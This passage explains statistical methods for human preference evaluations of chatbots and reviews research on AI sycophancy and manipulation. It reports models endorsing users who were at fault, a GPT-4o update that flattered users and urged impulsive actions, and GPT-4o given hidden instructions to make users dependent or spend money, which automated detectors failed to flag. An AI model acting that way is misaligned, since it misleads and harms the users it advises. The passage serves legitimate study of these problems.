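The assumed 8 points may be too low, since the readers in the short-story study differed more than that in how often they chose the reasoning model's story. The company can't estimate this variation well from its own data, because five people are a very small sample.

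A large number of judgements from a few evaluators can produce contradictory findings. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025) had several language models evaluate a medical chatbot's answers. According to one evaluator, the chatbot recommended seeking medical care significantly more often when patients' messages lacked detail. According to another, which read the same answers, it did so significantly less often. People might differ less sharply than these small language models did, but a significance test based on one evaluator's verdicts doesn't account for how the result might change with a different evaluator.

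A *mixed-effects model* can handle requests and raters together. For Plain and Warm it would be

log-odds that Warm wins = β + u(request) + v(rater).

Here β is Warm's overall advantage, u is how much a particular request favours Warm, and v is how much a particular rater favours Warm. The model treats the 40 requests and five raters as samples from larger groups, so variation in u and v makes the estimate of β less certain. Every rater judged every request, which helps to separate u from v but can't make up for having only five values of v.

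The sample-size formula doesn't cover this model. Card and colleagues recommend simulation, which for the company would go as follows:

1. Choose a true win rate and plausible amounts of variation among requests and raters.
2. Have a computer generate an invented set of votes from those assumptions.
3. Run the planned analysis and record whether it finds a significant preference in the right direction.
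4. Repeat this a few thousand times. The share of successes is the power.

The company can then try more requests or more raters and see which adds more power for the money. The result depends on assumptions that may be wrong, so Card and colleagues suggest calculating it for a range of values.

### Near ties on Chatbot Arena

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, a January 2026 preprint by Wilson Lee, also applies the formula n ≈ 2.63/δ², in this case to votes from Chatbot Arena. Lee examined 34 pairs of models with at least 200 votes each, excluding ties. The median preference margin was 32.1 points, which 26 votes would be enough to detect with 90% power. In six of the pairs, the margin was 10 points or less. The median among those six was 7.2 points, which would take about 506 votes to detect.

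The sample of 34 pairs, six of them near ties, is itself small. If the pairs were independent, the interval for the share of near ties would run from about 8% to 34%. Lee also suggests that pairs with a clear winner tend to attract more votes, so near ties may be more common among the pairs this analysis left out. In BigCodeArena, where voters can run the code two models wrote, 41% of comparisons were near ties.

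Lee found that correcting for clustering by prompt made almost no difference to the standard errors on Chatbot Arena, where visitors write their own prompts. More than 99.9% of the prompts for a given pair of models had only one vote, and with m = 1, the design effect is 1 whatever the value of ρ. The company has five votes per request, so it can't use this finding to justify skipping the correction. Lee also corrected only for correlation within prompts, and votes by the same visitor may be correlated too.

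According to the preprint, curated prompts, such as MT-Bench's fixed set of questions, make differences between models easier to detect. With 50 votes per pair, the median margin was 6.56 standard errors on MT-Bench and 3.87 on Chatbot Arena. For pairs of models that appeared in both, results varied about 1.5 times as much between prompts on Chatbot Arena as on MT-Bench.

Lee writes that margins were larger on MT-Bench, but the preprint's summary table shows they were slightly smaller, with a median of 28.5 points against 32.1 on the other set. The two sets contained different pairs of models, and MT-Bench had only 15 pairs, so this evidence doesn't reliably show which set had larger margins.

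The number of votes per prompt also affects the comparison of variances. A prompt with one vote can only have a win rate of 0% or 100%, so on Chatbot Arena any disagreement between voters looks like a difference between prompts. MT-Bench has several votes per question, so the two can be separated. Some of the 1.5-fold difference is therefore probably an artefact of the vote counts.

Similar prompts may still give more consistent results. If the company tested only requests that ask how to apologise, it might need fewer votes to find a winner. But it would have evidence only about apologies, and the winner could be different for other quarrels.

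Lee also tested whether an evaluator would need fewer votes if prompts were chosen adaptively. The procedure collects a few votes on every prompt, then collects the rest on the prompts where the margin looks largest. When Lee replayed MT-Bench votes this way, average power rose only from 6.7% to 8.1%. The preprint includes a proof that, when differences are spread fairly evenly across types of prompt, no such scheme does much better in the worst case than sampling each type in proportion to its frequency.

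### Choosing a sample size from a pilot

Lee recommends that evaluators first collect a *pilot*, a preliminary sample of 30 to 100 votes, and put its margin into the formula. In the worked example, a model wins 56% of 50 votes, which happens to be Warm's win rate too. δ is therefore 0.06, and the full study needs about 731 votes.

The pilot is too small to support such a precise number. A win rate of 56% in 50 independent votes has an interval of about 42% to 70%. At 70%, the full study would need only 66 votes. At 50%, there would be no preference to detect, and no sample would be large enough. The answer also changes dramatically if two voters change their minds:

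| Wins in a pilot of 50 | Win rate | Implied number of votes |
|---|---|---|
| 26 | 52% | 6,575 |
| 28 | 56% | 731 |
| 30 | 60% | 263 |

In support of pilots, Lee reports a correlation of 0.93 between margins after 50 votes and final margins. The pairs of models compared had widely different margins, many of them large. A pilot can therefore distinguish an easy comparison from a hard one, but the correlation doesn't show that it can distinguish 52% from 56%.

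It is better to start with the smallest margin that would change the company's decision. If Warm costs more to run and the company would adopt it only for a win rate of at least 55%, then δ is 0.05 and the formula gives about 1,050 independent judgements. With five judgements per request and ρ = 0.3, the company would need 2.2 times as many, or about 2,300 judgements across 460 requests. It should find out whether it can afford that many before it starts. The pilot could still help find unclear instructions and give a rough estimate of the number of ties.

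### When the result is not significant

The interval from 46% to 66% includes both 50%, which would mean no preference, and 60%, which would be a clear preference for Warm. The data therefore don't show either that readers like the two versions equally or that a larger study would find a preference.

To show that two versions are practically equal, the company needs an *equivalence test*. Before seeing the data, it decides which differences are too small to matter. For example, it might ignore any win rate between 45% and 55%. It then tests two hypotheses, that the true rate is 45% or lower and that it is 55% or higher. If it rejects both at the 5% level, it can conclude that the true rate lies between those limits.

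This is the same as checking whether a 90% confidence interval lies entirely between 45% and 55%. The interval is 90% instead of 95% because each of the two tests puts its whole 5% error rate on one side. With an effective sample size of 91, Warm's 90% interval runs from about 47% to 65%, so the test of Plain and Warm shows neither a preference nor equivalence.

Showing equivalence usually takes a lot of data. If readers had no preference, the company would need about 1,080 independent judgements for a 90% chance of passing this test. With a very large sample, a result can be both significant and equivalent. If Warm won 52% of 10,000 independent judgements, the company could be confident that readers slightly preferred Warm and that the preference was too small to matter by the company's own standard.

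The limits need a justification, because a company that wanted to declare its cheaper version "just as good" could set them at 35% and 65% and pass the test easily.

### Why significant results from small studies exaggerate

In a small study, only a large observed difference can be significant. Card and colleagues illustrate this with two dialogue systems, where 65% of the population prefers system B. With a sample of 100 people, the difference would be significant more than 80% of the time. With a sample of 25, it would be significant only about 30% of the time, and at least 18 people, or 72%, would have to vote for B. Every significant result in B's favour from the smaller sample therefore overstates the true 65%.

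The same would happen with Plain and Warm. At an effective sample size of 91, Warm needs a win rate of just over 60% for significance. If the true rate is 56%, the significant results in its favour would average about 63%. A reader who saw only those results would think Warm's margin over 50% was about 13 points, more than double the true margin of 6.

Significant results can point the wrong way. If Warm's true win rate is 52%, only about 7% of studies this size would reach significance, and about one in seven of those would favour Plain. The usual 5% threshold limits how often a test finds a difference when there is none, but it doesn't guarantee that 95% of significant findings are right.

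Multiple comparisons increase the chance of a false finding. With the twenty subgroups in the preregistration example, each tested at a 5% threshold, the probability of at least one false finding is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, if the tests are independent. A simple remedy, the *Bonferroni correction*, divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each subgroup would need a p-value below 0.25%.

Correcting for multiple comparisons increases the number of judgements needed. Six versions of the assistant would make 15 pairs, and using a significance threshold of 5%/15 for each would raise the requirement for a 6-point margin from 731 to about 1,235 independent judgements per pair. The company could avoid much of this increase by preregistering one main comparison.

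Checking the result during data collection is another form of multiple testing. If the company tested the difference after every 50 independent judgements, up to 200, and stopped as soon as it was significant, the false-positive rate would be about 13% instead of 5%. Some methods allow early looks, but they require a stricter threshold at each one.

### What happened when other labs repeated human evaluations

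These calculations assume that a second study would differ from the first only because of sampling. ReproHum, a project involving language-technology labs in several countries, studied what happens when other researchers repeat a human evaluation.

The project had trouble finding studies that it could repeat. For *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws* (2023), Belz, Thomson and colleagues searched papers from 2018 to 2022 in two leading publications. They found 116 that seemed suitable, after excluding expensive studies and those that needed specialists such as doctors. Fewer than 5% of the 116 included enough information to repeat the work, so the team wrote to the authors, and 39% replied. In the end, the team had complete information for at least one experiment from only 15 papers (13%). Many authors had been students who had since left without keeping their files.

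Belz and colleagues chose six experiments and found flaws in five. They therefore abandoned their plan to repeat the studies exactly. They decided instead to correct and standardise each experiment, have two labs run it, and compare the two labs' results.

By 2025 the project had results for 26 sets of evaluations. Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*, report the latest six, which had very different outcomes:

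| What raters judged | Raters per repeat | Was the order of the systems the same? |
|---|---|---|
| Which summary was most informative | 7 | Yes, for all 4 systems |
| Which paraphrase was closest in meaning | 120 | Yes, for all 4 systems in both repeats |
| Readability of questions and answers | 5 | Yes, for all 3 systems |
| Which of two summaries was better overall | 4 | Yes in one repeat, no in the other |
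| Whether a rewritten sentence kept its meaning | 6 | For 6 of 15 pairs of systems |
| Factual errors in definitions | 2 | For 1 of 3 pairs of systems |

Average readability scores fell by about 0.6 to 0.9 points on a five-point scale, but the order stayed the same. The new raters were evidently stricter with all three systems. In the study of rewritten sentences, the system that scored highest in the original scored lowest in the repeat, and about as many pairs kept their order as would be expected from a random ranking.

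The comparison of two summarisation systems most resembles the test of Plain and Warm. The original raters gave the systems average ranks of 1.38 and 1.57, where 1 is best. The first repeat gave 1.27 and 1.33, and the second gave 1.49 and 1.46. The second repeat reversed the order, but by only 0.03. Small samples would often produce such a reversal even if the first system were slightly better, so the two repeats don't necessarily contradict each other.

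Belz and colleagues used language models as an additional check, and the results agreed with those of the original study and the first repeat. This is some evidence that the second repeat was the unusual one, although models can share a bias with a group of human raters. Another repeat with many more people would be more convincing.

Across the 26 sets, studies with more raters tended to give more consistent results when repeated. The project measured how much the scores varied between repeats, relative to their average, and considered variation of up to about 10% good and above about 30% poor. Of the 14 sets with seven or more raters, 13 had variation below 23%. Results also varied somewhat less on average when raters compared outputs than when they scored each output separately (16% against 23%).

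This doesn't prove that adding raters caused the improvement, because the studies also differed in task, format and the size of the gap between systems. In the paraphrasing study, the best system scored 58 on a scale from −100 to 100 and the next scored −6, a gap that most panels would find. One set of evaluations with only three raters per study varied by less than 3%.

A repeat study can also fail for reasons other than sample size. In *ReproHum #0927-03*, Dinkar, Abercrombie and Rieser could not reproduce a comparison of how fluently language models continued a text. Their participants were more inclined to prefer one of the responses than the original participants had been. They had limited information about the original study and couldn't recruit from the same pool, so they couldn't tell whether the participants or some detail of the procedure caused the difference.

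The company could repeat its test with five new raters and 40 new requests. If Warm's true win rate is 56%, and requests and raters vary as much as in the earlier calculation, the new panel would favour Plain about one time in six.

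## Can people prefer an answer that is bad for them?

With enough raters and requests, the company could establish that readers prefer Warm, but they might prefer it because it takes the user's side. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users more than the case warrants. Sycophantic advice about a quarrel can please the person asking while making the quarrel harder to end. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI models side with users, then tested how this affects people's judgement of their own conflicts.

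### How often models take the user's side

Earlier tests of sycophancy mostly checked whether a model would agree with a false claim, such as that Nice is the capital of France. Cheng and colleagues checked whether a model would affirm the user, including the user's actions and self-image. If someone writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model answers "You did what's right for you", the answer contradicts what the user said but still affirms what the user did.

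The team gave 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, three sets of prompts. Another language model then checked whether each answer explicitly affirmed what the user had done or planned to do. The *action endorsement rate* is

affirming answers / (affirming answers + non-affirming answers),

which leaves out answers that took no explicit position.

| Prompts | Number | Human rate | Average for the models |
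|---|---|---|---|
| General requests for advice | 3,027 | 39% | "48% higher" than humans |
| Reddit posts whose writers readers had judged to be in the wrong | 2,000 | 0% | 51% |
| Statements about harmful or dishonest acts | 6,560 | none given | 47% |

The Reddit posts come from r/AmITheAsshole, a forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was at fault. The human rate for these posts is 0% because the team chose only posts whose writers the readers had judged to be at fault. One of the dishonest acts was pasting a former supervisor's signature onto some work.

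According to the paper's summary, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, but the results section gives 48%. Either figure could be a relative increase or a difference in percentage points. Humans affirmed 39% of actions, so a 48% relative increase would put the models at about 58%, while a difference of 48 percentage points would put them at about 87%. The chart's caption describes each model's bar as a difference from the 39% baseline, which favours the percentage-point reading.

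The endorsement rate also counts only answers that take an explicit position, and the median model took one on only 885 of the 3,027 general requests. A model that usually sets out both sides and sometimes approves could therefore have a high rate.

### What the sycophantic answers changed

Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In studies 2a and 2b, 1,605 participants imagined having written one of four r/AmITheAsshole posts. The forum had judged the writer of each post to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had taken the writer's side. Participants didn't know the forum's verdict. Each participant read one reply, which either affirmed the writer's actions or agreed with the forum. They then wrote a message to the other person in the dispute and rated, on seven-point scales, how far they were in the right and how willing they were to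 repair the relationship, for example by apologising or changing their own behaviour.

The 800 people in study 3 each recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a model for eight turns. One group talked to a model that affirmed their actions about as often as leading commercial systems do. The other group's model disapproved of their actions.

Each figure below is the estimated difference that a sycophantic answer made, in points on a seven-point scale:

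| Participants' rating | Study 2a (imagined) | Study 2b (imagined) | Study 3 (own conflict) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of returning for advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

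All of these differences are statistically significant after correcting for testing several outcomes. A developer who collected only the last four ratings would have chosen the sycophantic model every time. The effect on willingness to repair was smallest in the most realistic study, at about 10% of the other group's average, compared with 28% in study 2a.

The messages participants wrote to the other person offer some evidence beyond the rating scales. In an exploratory analysis, 75% of the non-sycophantic group apologised or admitted fault in their message, compared with 50% of the sycophantic group. The sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may partly explain the difference.

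Study 2a also varied the tone of the reply, which was either warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like. Tone had no clear effect on how right participants felt or how willing they were to make amends. This suggests that a friendly tone alone doesn't cause this kind of harm, which matters for Warm.

In study 2b, participants believed that either a person or an AI had written the reply. Those who believed it was an AI trusted the reply less and rated its quality 0.64 points lower, but the sycophantic version influenced both groups about equally. The effect was stronger among participants who thought the adviser was objective. The researchers measured this impression but didn't assign it, so it may not have caused the stronger effect. Participants often described sycophantic models as "fair" or "honest", so some apparently took agreement as a sign of objectivity.

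### Limits of the experiments

The participants reported what they intended to do, and nobody checked what they did later. Someone who feels vindicated after the conversation may still apologise the next day, and a planned apology may never happen. The messages in studies 2a and 2b are closer to behaviour, but the disputes were imagined, so the writer gave up nothing by apologising.

The experiments also had no neutral condition. Cheng and colleagues found that people often read "neutral" replies as approval, so they compared approval with disapproval. The 1.03-point difference in study 3 could mean that the sycophantic model made people surer of themselves, that the other model made them less sure, or both. We can't tell from the study whether people would have been better off without any advice.

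Study 3 also did not establish who was at fault in the real conflicts. Some participants may not have owed anyone an apology, in which case a model that discouraged one would have been right. This is less of a problem in the imagined disputes, where the forum had voted against the writer.

Each participant saw only one version, so the higher ratings came from people who hadn't compared the two. Someone who read a flattering reply next to a critical one might notice the flattery and prefer the critical reply, or might like the flattery even more by contrast. The company therefore can't tell from these experiments what would happen in a pairwise comparison like its own.

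In July 2026, *Science* published a letter by Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, about the paper. Meng accepted that the experiments had found a causal effect but questioned the human baselines, because people also flatter each other in ordinary life and comments from strangers online may not reflect how a friend would respond. According to excerpts in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026), Meng also warned that reducing sycophancy could make assistants seem less empathetic and harder to use.

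In their reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, Cheng and colleagues agreed that no single baseline is perfect, because people use the same assistant as an adviser, an editor and a source of neutral outside opinion. They chose judgements from people with no stake in the conflict because many users expect neutrality from AI, and their findings also held with ratings from crowdworkers. They left open whether people close to the user would side with the user more or less often. Meng's objection applies mainly to the claim of 49% more affirmation. The experiments compared two kinds of AI reply, so their results don't depend on how often humans flatter.

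### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Almost a year before the *Science* paper, OpenAI released a sycophantic version of GPT-4o that had passed the company's tests. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

In one stage of training, the model writes responses to prompts and several *reward signals* score them. Training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes involving memory and newer data. Each of these changes had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI initially assessed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

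Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared sets of prompts, and the results generally looked good. It also gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. These users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI had no pre-release test for it.

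OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' unease. It began releasing the new version on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI realised that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

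The users' approval did not reveal the model's sycophancy, a fault that OpenAI already knew about. The company had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o before, and its published guidelines for model behaviour discourage it. OpenAI has since said that it will add tests for sycophancy and block releases over problems with behaviour even when A/B results look good.

The episode is much weaker evidence of harm. OpenAI's account has no measurements of what users came to believe, how they felt or what they did after talking to the new version. It also gives no figures from the A/B test, so we don't know how strongly users preferred the update. User feedback had some use, because it was among the signals OpenAI was watching that weekend when it recognised the problem.

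### How users rated potentially disempowering conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied real conversations with Claude, which is made by Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain worked at the time. They call an interaction disempowering if it leads a person to hold less accurate beliefs, make value judgements that aren't authentically their own, or act against their values.

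A transcript rarely reveals a person's real values, so the team mostly measured *disempowerment potential*, meaning signs that a conversation could have one of these effects. For example, if an assistant confirms a user's delusion about a government plot, the potential for distorted beliefs is severe. If a user regularly asks the assistant whether they are a good person, the potential for distorted value judgements is moderate.

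Claude Opus 4.5 classified 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. About one in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. Moderate or severe potential for distortion of any kind was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%. The assistant most often put beliefs at risk by validating what the user already thought, and these beliefs were most commonly about another person's thoughts or feelings.

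The team then classified over 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three kinds of disempowerment, users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential than to the average conversation.

Approval ratings were below average for conversations with signs that the harm had already happened, whether as distorted actions or distorted value judgements. For example, some users had sent a partner or relative messages that Claude had drafted, then returned to say "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their intuition. But Anthropic notes in its summary that users who adopted false beliefs and seemed to act on them still rated their conversations favourably.

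The lower ratings after regretted actions are partly a result of the method, because the classifier looked for expressions of regret, and people who regret following advice are likely to press thumbs-down. The high ratings from people with false beliefs are more revealing, because someone who doesn't know that an answer misled them has no reason to complain.

These ratings have other weaknesses. People choose whether to leave one, and they may do so mostly after unusually good or bad conversations. Each rating applies to a whole conversation, and we can't know how the same user would have rated a more careful answer. A user who asks for the exact words of a difficult message may just want help with writing, so the potential for harm doesn't mean that harm occurred. The automated labels were within one level of human labels more than 95% of the time, but this is a lenient standard for a scale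 with only four levels.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether training on preferences would encourage such answers. They wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and used one of Anthropic's preference models to select among them. A *preference model* is a program trained to predict which response people would prefer, and developers use it as a reward signal. The selection didn't change the share of disempowering answers much, so it didn't reliably correct the tendency seen in the thumbs ratings. Anthropic had trained this model to favour honest and harmless answers as well as helpful ones, which may be why it didn't show that tendency itself.

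### Receptiveness and deference

Approval often reflects real value. People can usually tell whether an answer dealt with their question, and OpenAI still says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. In the trial by Wan and colleagues, the outpatients who were more satisfied also had to repeat fewer questions.

Some of what looks like flattery may also be useful. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes deference, in which the user's view changes the model's own judgement, from *conversational receptiveness*, in which the model acknowledges the user's view and engages with it thoughtfully, whether or not it agrees.

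Suppose one of the company's 40 requests comes from a man who told his sister a friend's secret and wants to know whether the friend is overreacting. If an assistant would otherwise judge that he was wrong, it could answer in four ways:

| | Independent judgement | Deference |
|---|---|---|
| Receptive | "I can see why you wanted her advice, but it was his secret, and I think you owe him an apology." | "I can see why you wanted her advice, and I don't think you did anything wrong." |
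| Dismissive | "You were wrong to tell her. Apologise." | "You did nothing wrong." |

Isley and colleagues argue that common measures of sycophancy penalise answers that tell users they are wrong in receptive language. They had a language model rewrite Reddit comments in more receptive language while still telling the poster they were in the wrong. The rewritten comments got higher sycophancy scores, although the verdict was the same in 97.9% of cases.

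Those scores count features such as validation and indirectness. In their *Science* paper, Cheng and colleagues instead counted explicit approval of the user's actions, so this criticism largely doesn't apply to it. But another new finding does apply to it. Participants thought a poster was not in the wrong 27% of the time even when the top Reddit comment and an AI model had both judged that the poster was. A model that sides with a poster on r/AmITheAsshole may therefore be expressing a reasonable minority view.

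In a preregistered experiment, 200 people each read five posts and, for each post, compared an original reply with a more receptive version that reached the same verdict against the poster. When a person had written the original, participants rated the quality of the receptive version 1.50 points higher on a seven-point scale. They also thought the poster would be more likely to listen to it, and said they would rather take their own problems to its author. The difference in quality ratings was 1.66 points among participants who agreed the poster was wrong, so the preference didn't depend on sympathy for the poster's case.

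It is less clear how much of the 1.50 points is due to receptiveness. When an AI model had written the original reply, a more receptive version gained only 0.13 points, even though its measured receptiveness rose almost as much. Isley and colleagues point out that the models' replies were already quite receptive, so further increases may have mattered less. But a language model rewrote the Reddit comments, which were often blunt, so the new versions may also have been more fluent. The experiment measured stated preferences and predictions about the posters, not whether the posters listened.

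The team measured deference separately. They described each conflict to a model twice, once from the user's point of view and once in the third person, and compared how much fault it assigned:

deference score = P(less fault for the user in the first-person version) + ½ × P(same fault in both).

A score of 0.5 means that taking the user's point of view doesn't shift the verdict in either direction on average. GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored between 0.47 and 0.50. When the researchers told the models to be more receptive, Claude's score rose from 0.47 to 0.56 and Gemini's from 0.49 to 0.54. At 0.56, the share of cases in which the model is more lenient towards the user is 12 percentage points higher than the share in which it is harsher.

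They largely avoided this shift by having the models answer first and then reword the answer without changing its judgement. Claude then scored 0.48 and Gemini 0.50, and both became much more receptive. A developer can therefore make an assistant more considerate without making it more deferential, at least by this measure. The measure wouldn't detect a model that was too lenient with everyone, because that model would give the same mild verdict both times.

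### When preference and benefit diverge

A person's rating can reflect only what they know and care about at the time. Someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula can try it immediately and is the one who suffers if it fails, so the answer they prefer should usually be the one that is better for them. But a formula that works today may contain a mistake that appears later.

What people prefer and what is good for them are more likely to differ when the harm comes later. The woman whose friend has stopped answering might feel better as soon as she reads that the quarrel wasn't her fault, but it could take months for her to lose the friendship. A thumbs-up right after the conversation would record only her relief. Some harms could take even longer to appear. Stanford (2026) quotes Cheng as worrying that people will lose the skills to deal with difficult social situations. Detecting that loss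 would take a much longer trial.

Preference ratings can also miss harm to other people. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, the participant rated the advice, but the other person in the conflict did not. Advice that spares someone an awkward apology might be good for them but bad for their friend. The user isn't necessarily mistaken to prefer it, so even a perfectly informed user could approve of an answer that does more harm than good overall.

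A third reason is that the user may be unable to check the facts. When a user describes a quarrel with a friend, neither the user nor the assistant knows what the friend was thinking. The assistant's guess can still sound convincing, because a confident tone can make claims seem more accurate than they are. If the guess is wrong, the user may never find out, and so may never lower their rating.

Flattering advice about a quarrel often involves all of these problems, so approval is an especially poor measure of its benefits. But an answer people dislike can also fail to help them. If Plain is so blunt that the man stops reading, its correct verdict won't help him or his friend.

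### Does Warm defer to its users?

The company's preregistered analysis looks separately at requests in which the writer admits some fault. Suppose there are 15 of these and the 200 judgements divide like this:

| | Judgements | Wins for Warm | Warm's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer admits some fault | 75 | 52 | 69.3% |
| Other requests | 125 | 60 | 48.0% |
| All requests | 200 | 112 | 56.0% |

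All of Warm's lead would then come from the requests where siding with the writer is riskiest. With the same within-prompt correlation of 0.3, the 95% interval for the 21-point gap runs from about 1 to 42 points, even without allowing for differences between raters. The gap is too uncertain to establish much, but it would be a good reason to read those 15 pairs of responses closely.

If Warm tells the man that he did nothing wrong, the raters may be rewarding deference. If Warm kindly tells him to apologise and Plain says the same thing curtly, the raters may be rewarding receptiveness, and Warm could well be the better version. To separate these explanations, the company could write a third set of responses that gives Plain's verdicts in Warm's tone. If new raters prefer this set to Plain, they like the tone. If they prefer Warm to this set, they probably like Warm's verdicts.

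Warm gives the woman the same advice as Plain, so its response isn't deferential, and its sympathy may make her more willing to take that advice. But Warm also assures her, without grounds, that her friend will almost certainly reply. This may comfort her today but make the silence more painful if no reply comes.

The company's raters also differ from the participants in study 3, who judged a model that had taken their side. The five raters have no part in these quarrels, so Warm isn't flattering them. If Warm's appeal depends on flattery, users may prefer it more than 56% of the time, and the panel's votes would underestimate how attractive the worse advice is.

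## Can an effect on users be predicted from the model's output?

Measuring how a conversation affected someone is slow and expensive, so developers would like to predict the effect from a score of the model's output. The score could be a panel's preference, a program's rating of how manipulative the text is, or the model's accuracy on a test. Researchers have checked several such scores against what real people went on to believe or decide, and most predicted those outcomes poorly.

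### What makes a proxy valid

A proxy is valid for an outcome if its scores track that outcome. It can be valid across conversations, meaning that higher-scoring conversations help people more, or across systems, meaning that the system with the higher average score helps people more. To choose between Plain and Warm, the company needs a proxy that is valid across systems, and one that is valid across conversations may not be valid across systems.

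Suppose 400 people who have quarrelled with a friend talk to Plain or Warm, and raters score how helpful each conversation looks from 1 to 7. A month later, the company asks whether the friends have made up:

| Version and quarrel | People | Mean rating | Made up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, minor quarrel | 100 | 5.0 | 80% |
| Plain, serious quarrel | 100 | 3.5 | 40% |
| Warm, minor quarrel | 100 | 5.5 | 75% |
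| Warm, serious quarrel | 100 | 4.0 | 35% |

Within each version, people whose conversations got higher ratings were more likely to make up, because minor quarrels are easier to advise on and to resolve. But Warm had a higher average rating than Plain (4.75 against 4.25) and a smaller share of users who made up (55% against 60%), so choosing a version by its ratings would mean choosing the worse one.

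Researchers usually measure how closely a proxy tracks an outcome with a correlation, r, which runs from −1 to 1. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in the outcome that a straight-line prediction from the proxy accounts for, so a correlation of 0.3 accounts for 9%. A proxy with a high correlation can still get the size of an effect wrong. For example, a proxy that always predicted twice the real change would have a correlation of 1.

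The test also has to use new conversations, because a proxy tends to look better than it is when tested on the data used to build it. This probably happened with the automated judge of short stories. If the company wants to use the proxy on future versions of its assistant, the test should include a version that the proxy's designers hadn't seen.

### Manipulation detectors and belief change

In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) tested whether automated detectors of manipulation can predict how far people's beliefs move. They call their dataset and the theory behind it PUPPET. They recruited 1,035 people in the United States and Britain, who each picked an everyday question, such as whether to start investing. Participants first rated their agreement with a related statement on a slider from 0 to 100. For the investing question, the statement was that investing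 more money is generally beneficial, even in high-risk investments. Participants then discussed their question with GPT-4o for five to ten turns and rated the statement again.

In some conversations, GPT-4o had hidden instructions to pursue an aim that could harm the user, such as making them dependent on the AI or getting them to spend money. In others, the aim was meant to benefit the user, and in the rest GPT-4o had no hidden aim. Some versions also used details from a questionnaire about the user's life and personality.

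Participants whose assistant had harmful instructions had about twice the odds of moving towards the harmful belief as participants whose assistant had no harmful aim. Across the whole study, ratings moved up or down by an average of 15.7 points.

The researchers then had GPT-4o score every transcript using instructions from earlier work on detecting manipulation, deception and persuasion. They correlated nine such scores with the size of each person's belief change. A general rating of how persuasive the assistant had been had the strongest correlation, 0.137, which accounts for about 2% of the variation. The other eight correlations lay between −0.049 and 0.039, and none was distinguishable from zero.

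This is a hard test for a manipulation detector, because the outcome was the size of the change in belief in either direction. If honest advice moves someone by 20 points, a good detector should still give that conversation a low score. Movement towards the harmful belief would be a better-matched outcome. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that finding manipulative language is worthwhile in itself and is a different task from predicting its effect. Still, a developer can't use a low manipulation score as evidence that its chatbot doesn't change users' beliefs.

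Some of the 15.7 points may also be noise, since few people would put a slider in exactly the same place twice. Everyone in the study had a conversation, so there is no way to tell how far the ratings would have moved without one. Such noise lowers the correlation with any proxy, however good.

The study doesn't directly test human raters, because its detectors were automated. Two trained annotators rated 17 full conversations to check that GPT-4o had followed its instructions. They agreed well on whether it had pursued a hidden aim (α = 0.80) and less well on how manipulative it had been (α = 0.61). People might predict belief change better than the detectors did, or the same smooth wording might mislead them too.

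### Asking a model to predict the change

Shen and colleagues also asked four language models to predict each person's second rating directly from the transcript, the statement and the person's first rating. The last column below is the average of the predicted rating minus the actual rating, so a negative number means the predictions were too low on average.

| Model | Correlation with the actual change | Average size of error | Average error with its sign |
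|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.460 | 14.3 points | −1.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.436 | 16.6 points | +2.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.409 | 15.9 points | +2.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.384 | 15.6 points | −0.1 |

These correlations are much higher than the detectors', but the comparison isn't quite fair because the models were given the first rating, which by itself helps predict the change. For example, someone who starts at 95 can rise by only 5 points but fall by 95. To find out how much the transcript adds, we would need to compare these predictions with ones based on the first rating alone.

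The models also predicted individual changes poorly. Predicting no change for everyone would have given an average error of 15.7 points, the average size of the change. GPT-4o's average error was 1.4 points lower, DeepSeek's model did about the same, and the other two did worse. On a measure that gives large errors extra weight, all four did slightly better than predicting no change, so their predictions had some value.

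A model's average error can't really show whether it underestimates or overestimates how much people's beliefs change, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose one person moves up by 10 points and another moves down by 10, and a model predicts 30 points in each direction. Its average error is zero, even though both predicted changes are three times the actual size. Shen and colleagues nevertheless interpret GPT-4o's negative average error as a tendency to underestimate change, and the positive errors of Gemini and Llama as a tendency to overestimate it.

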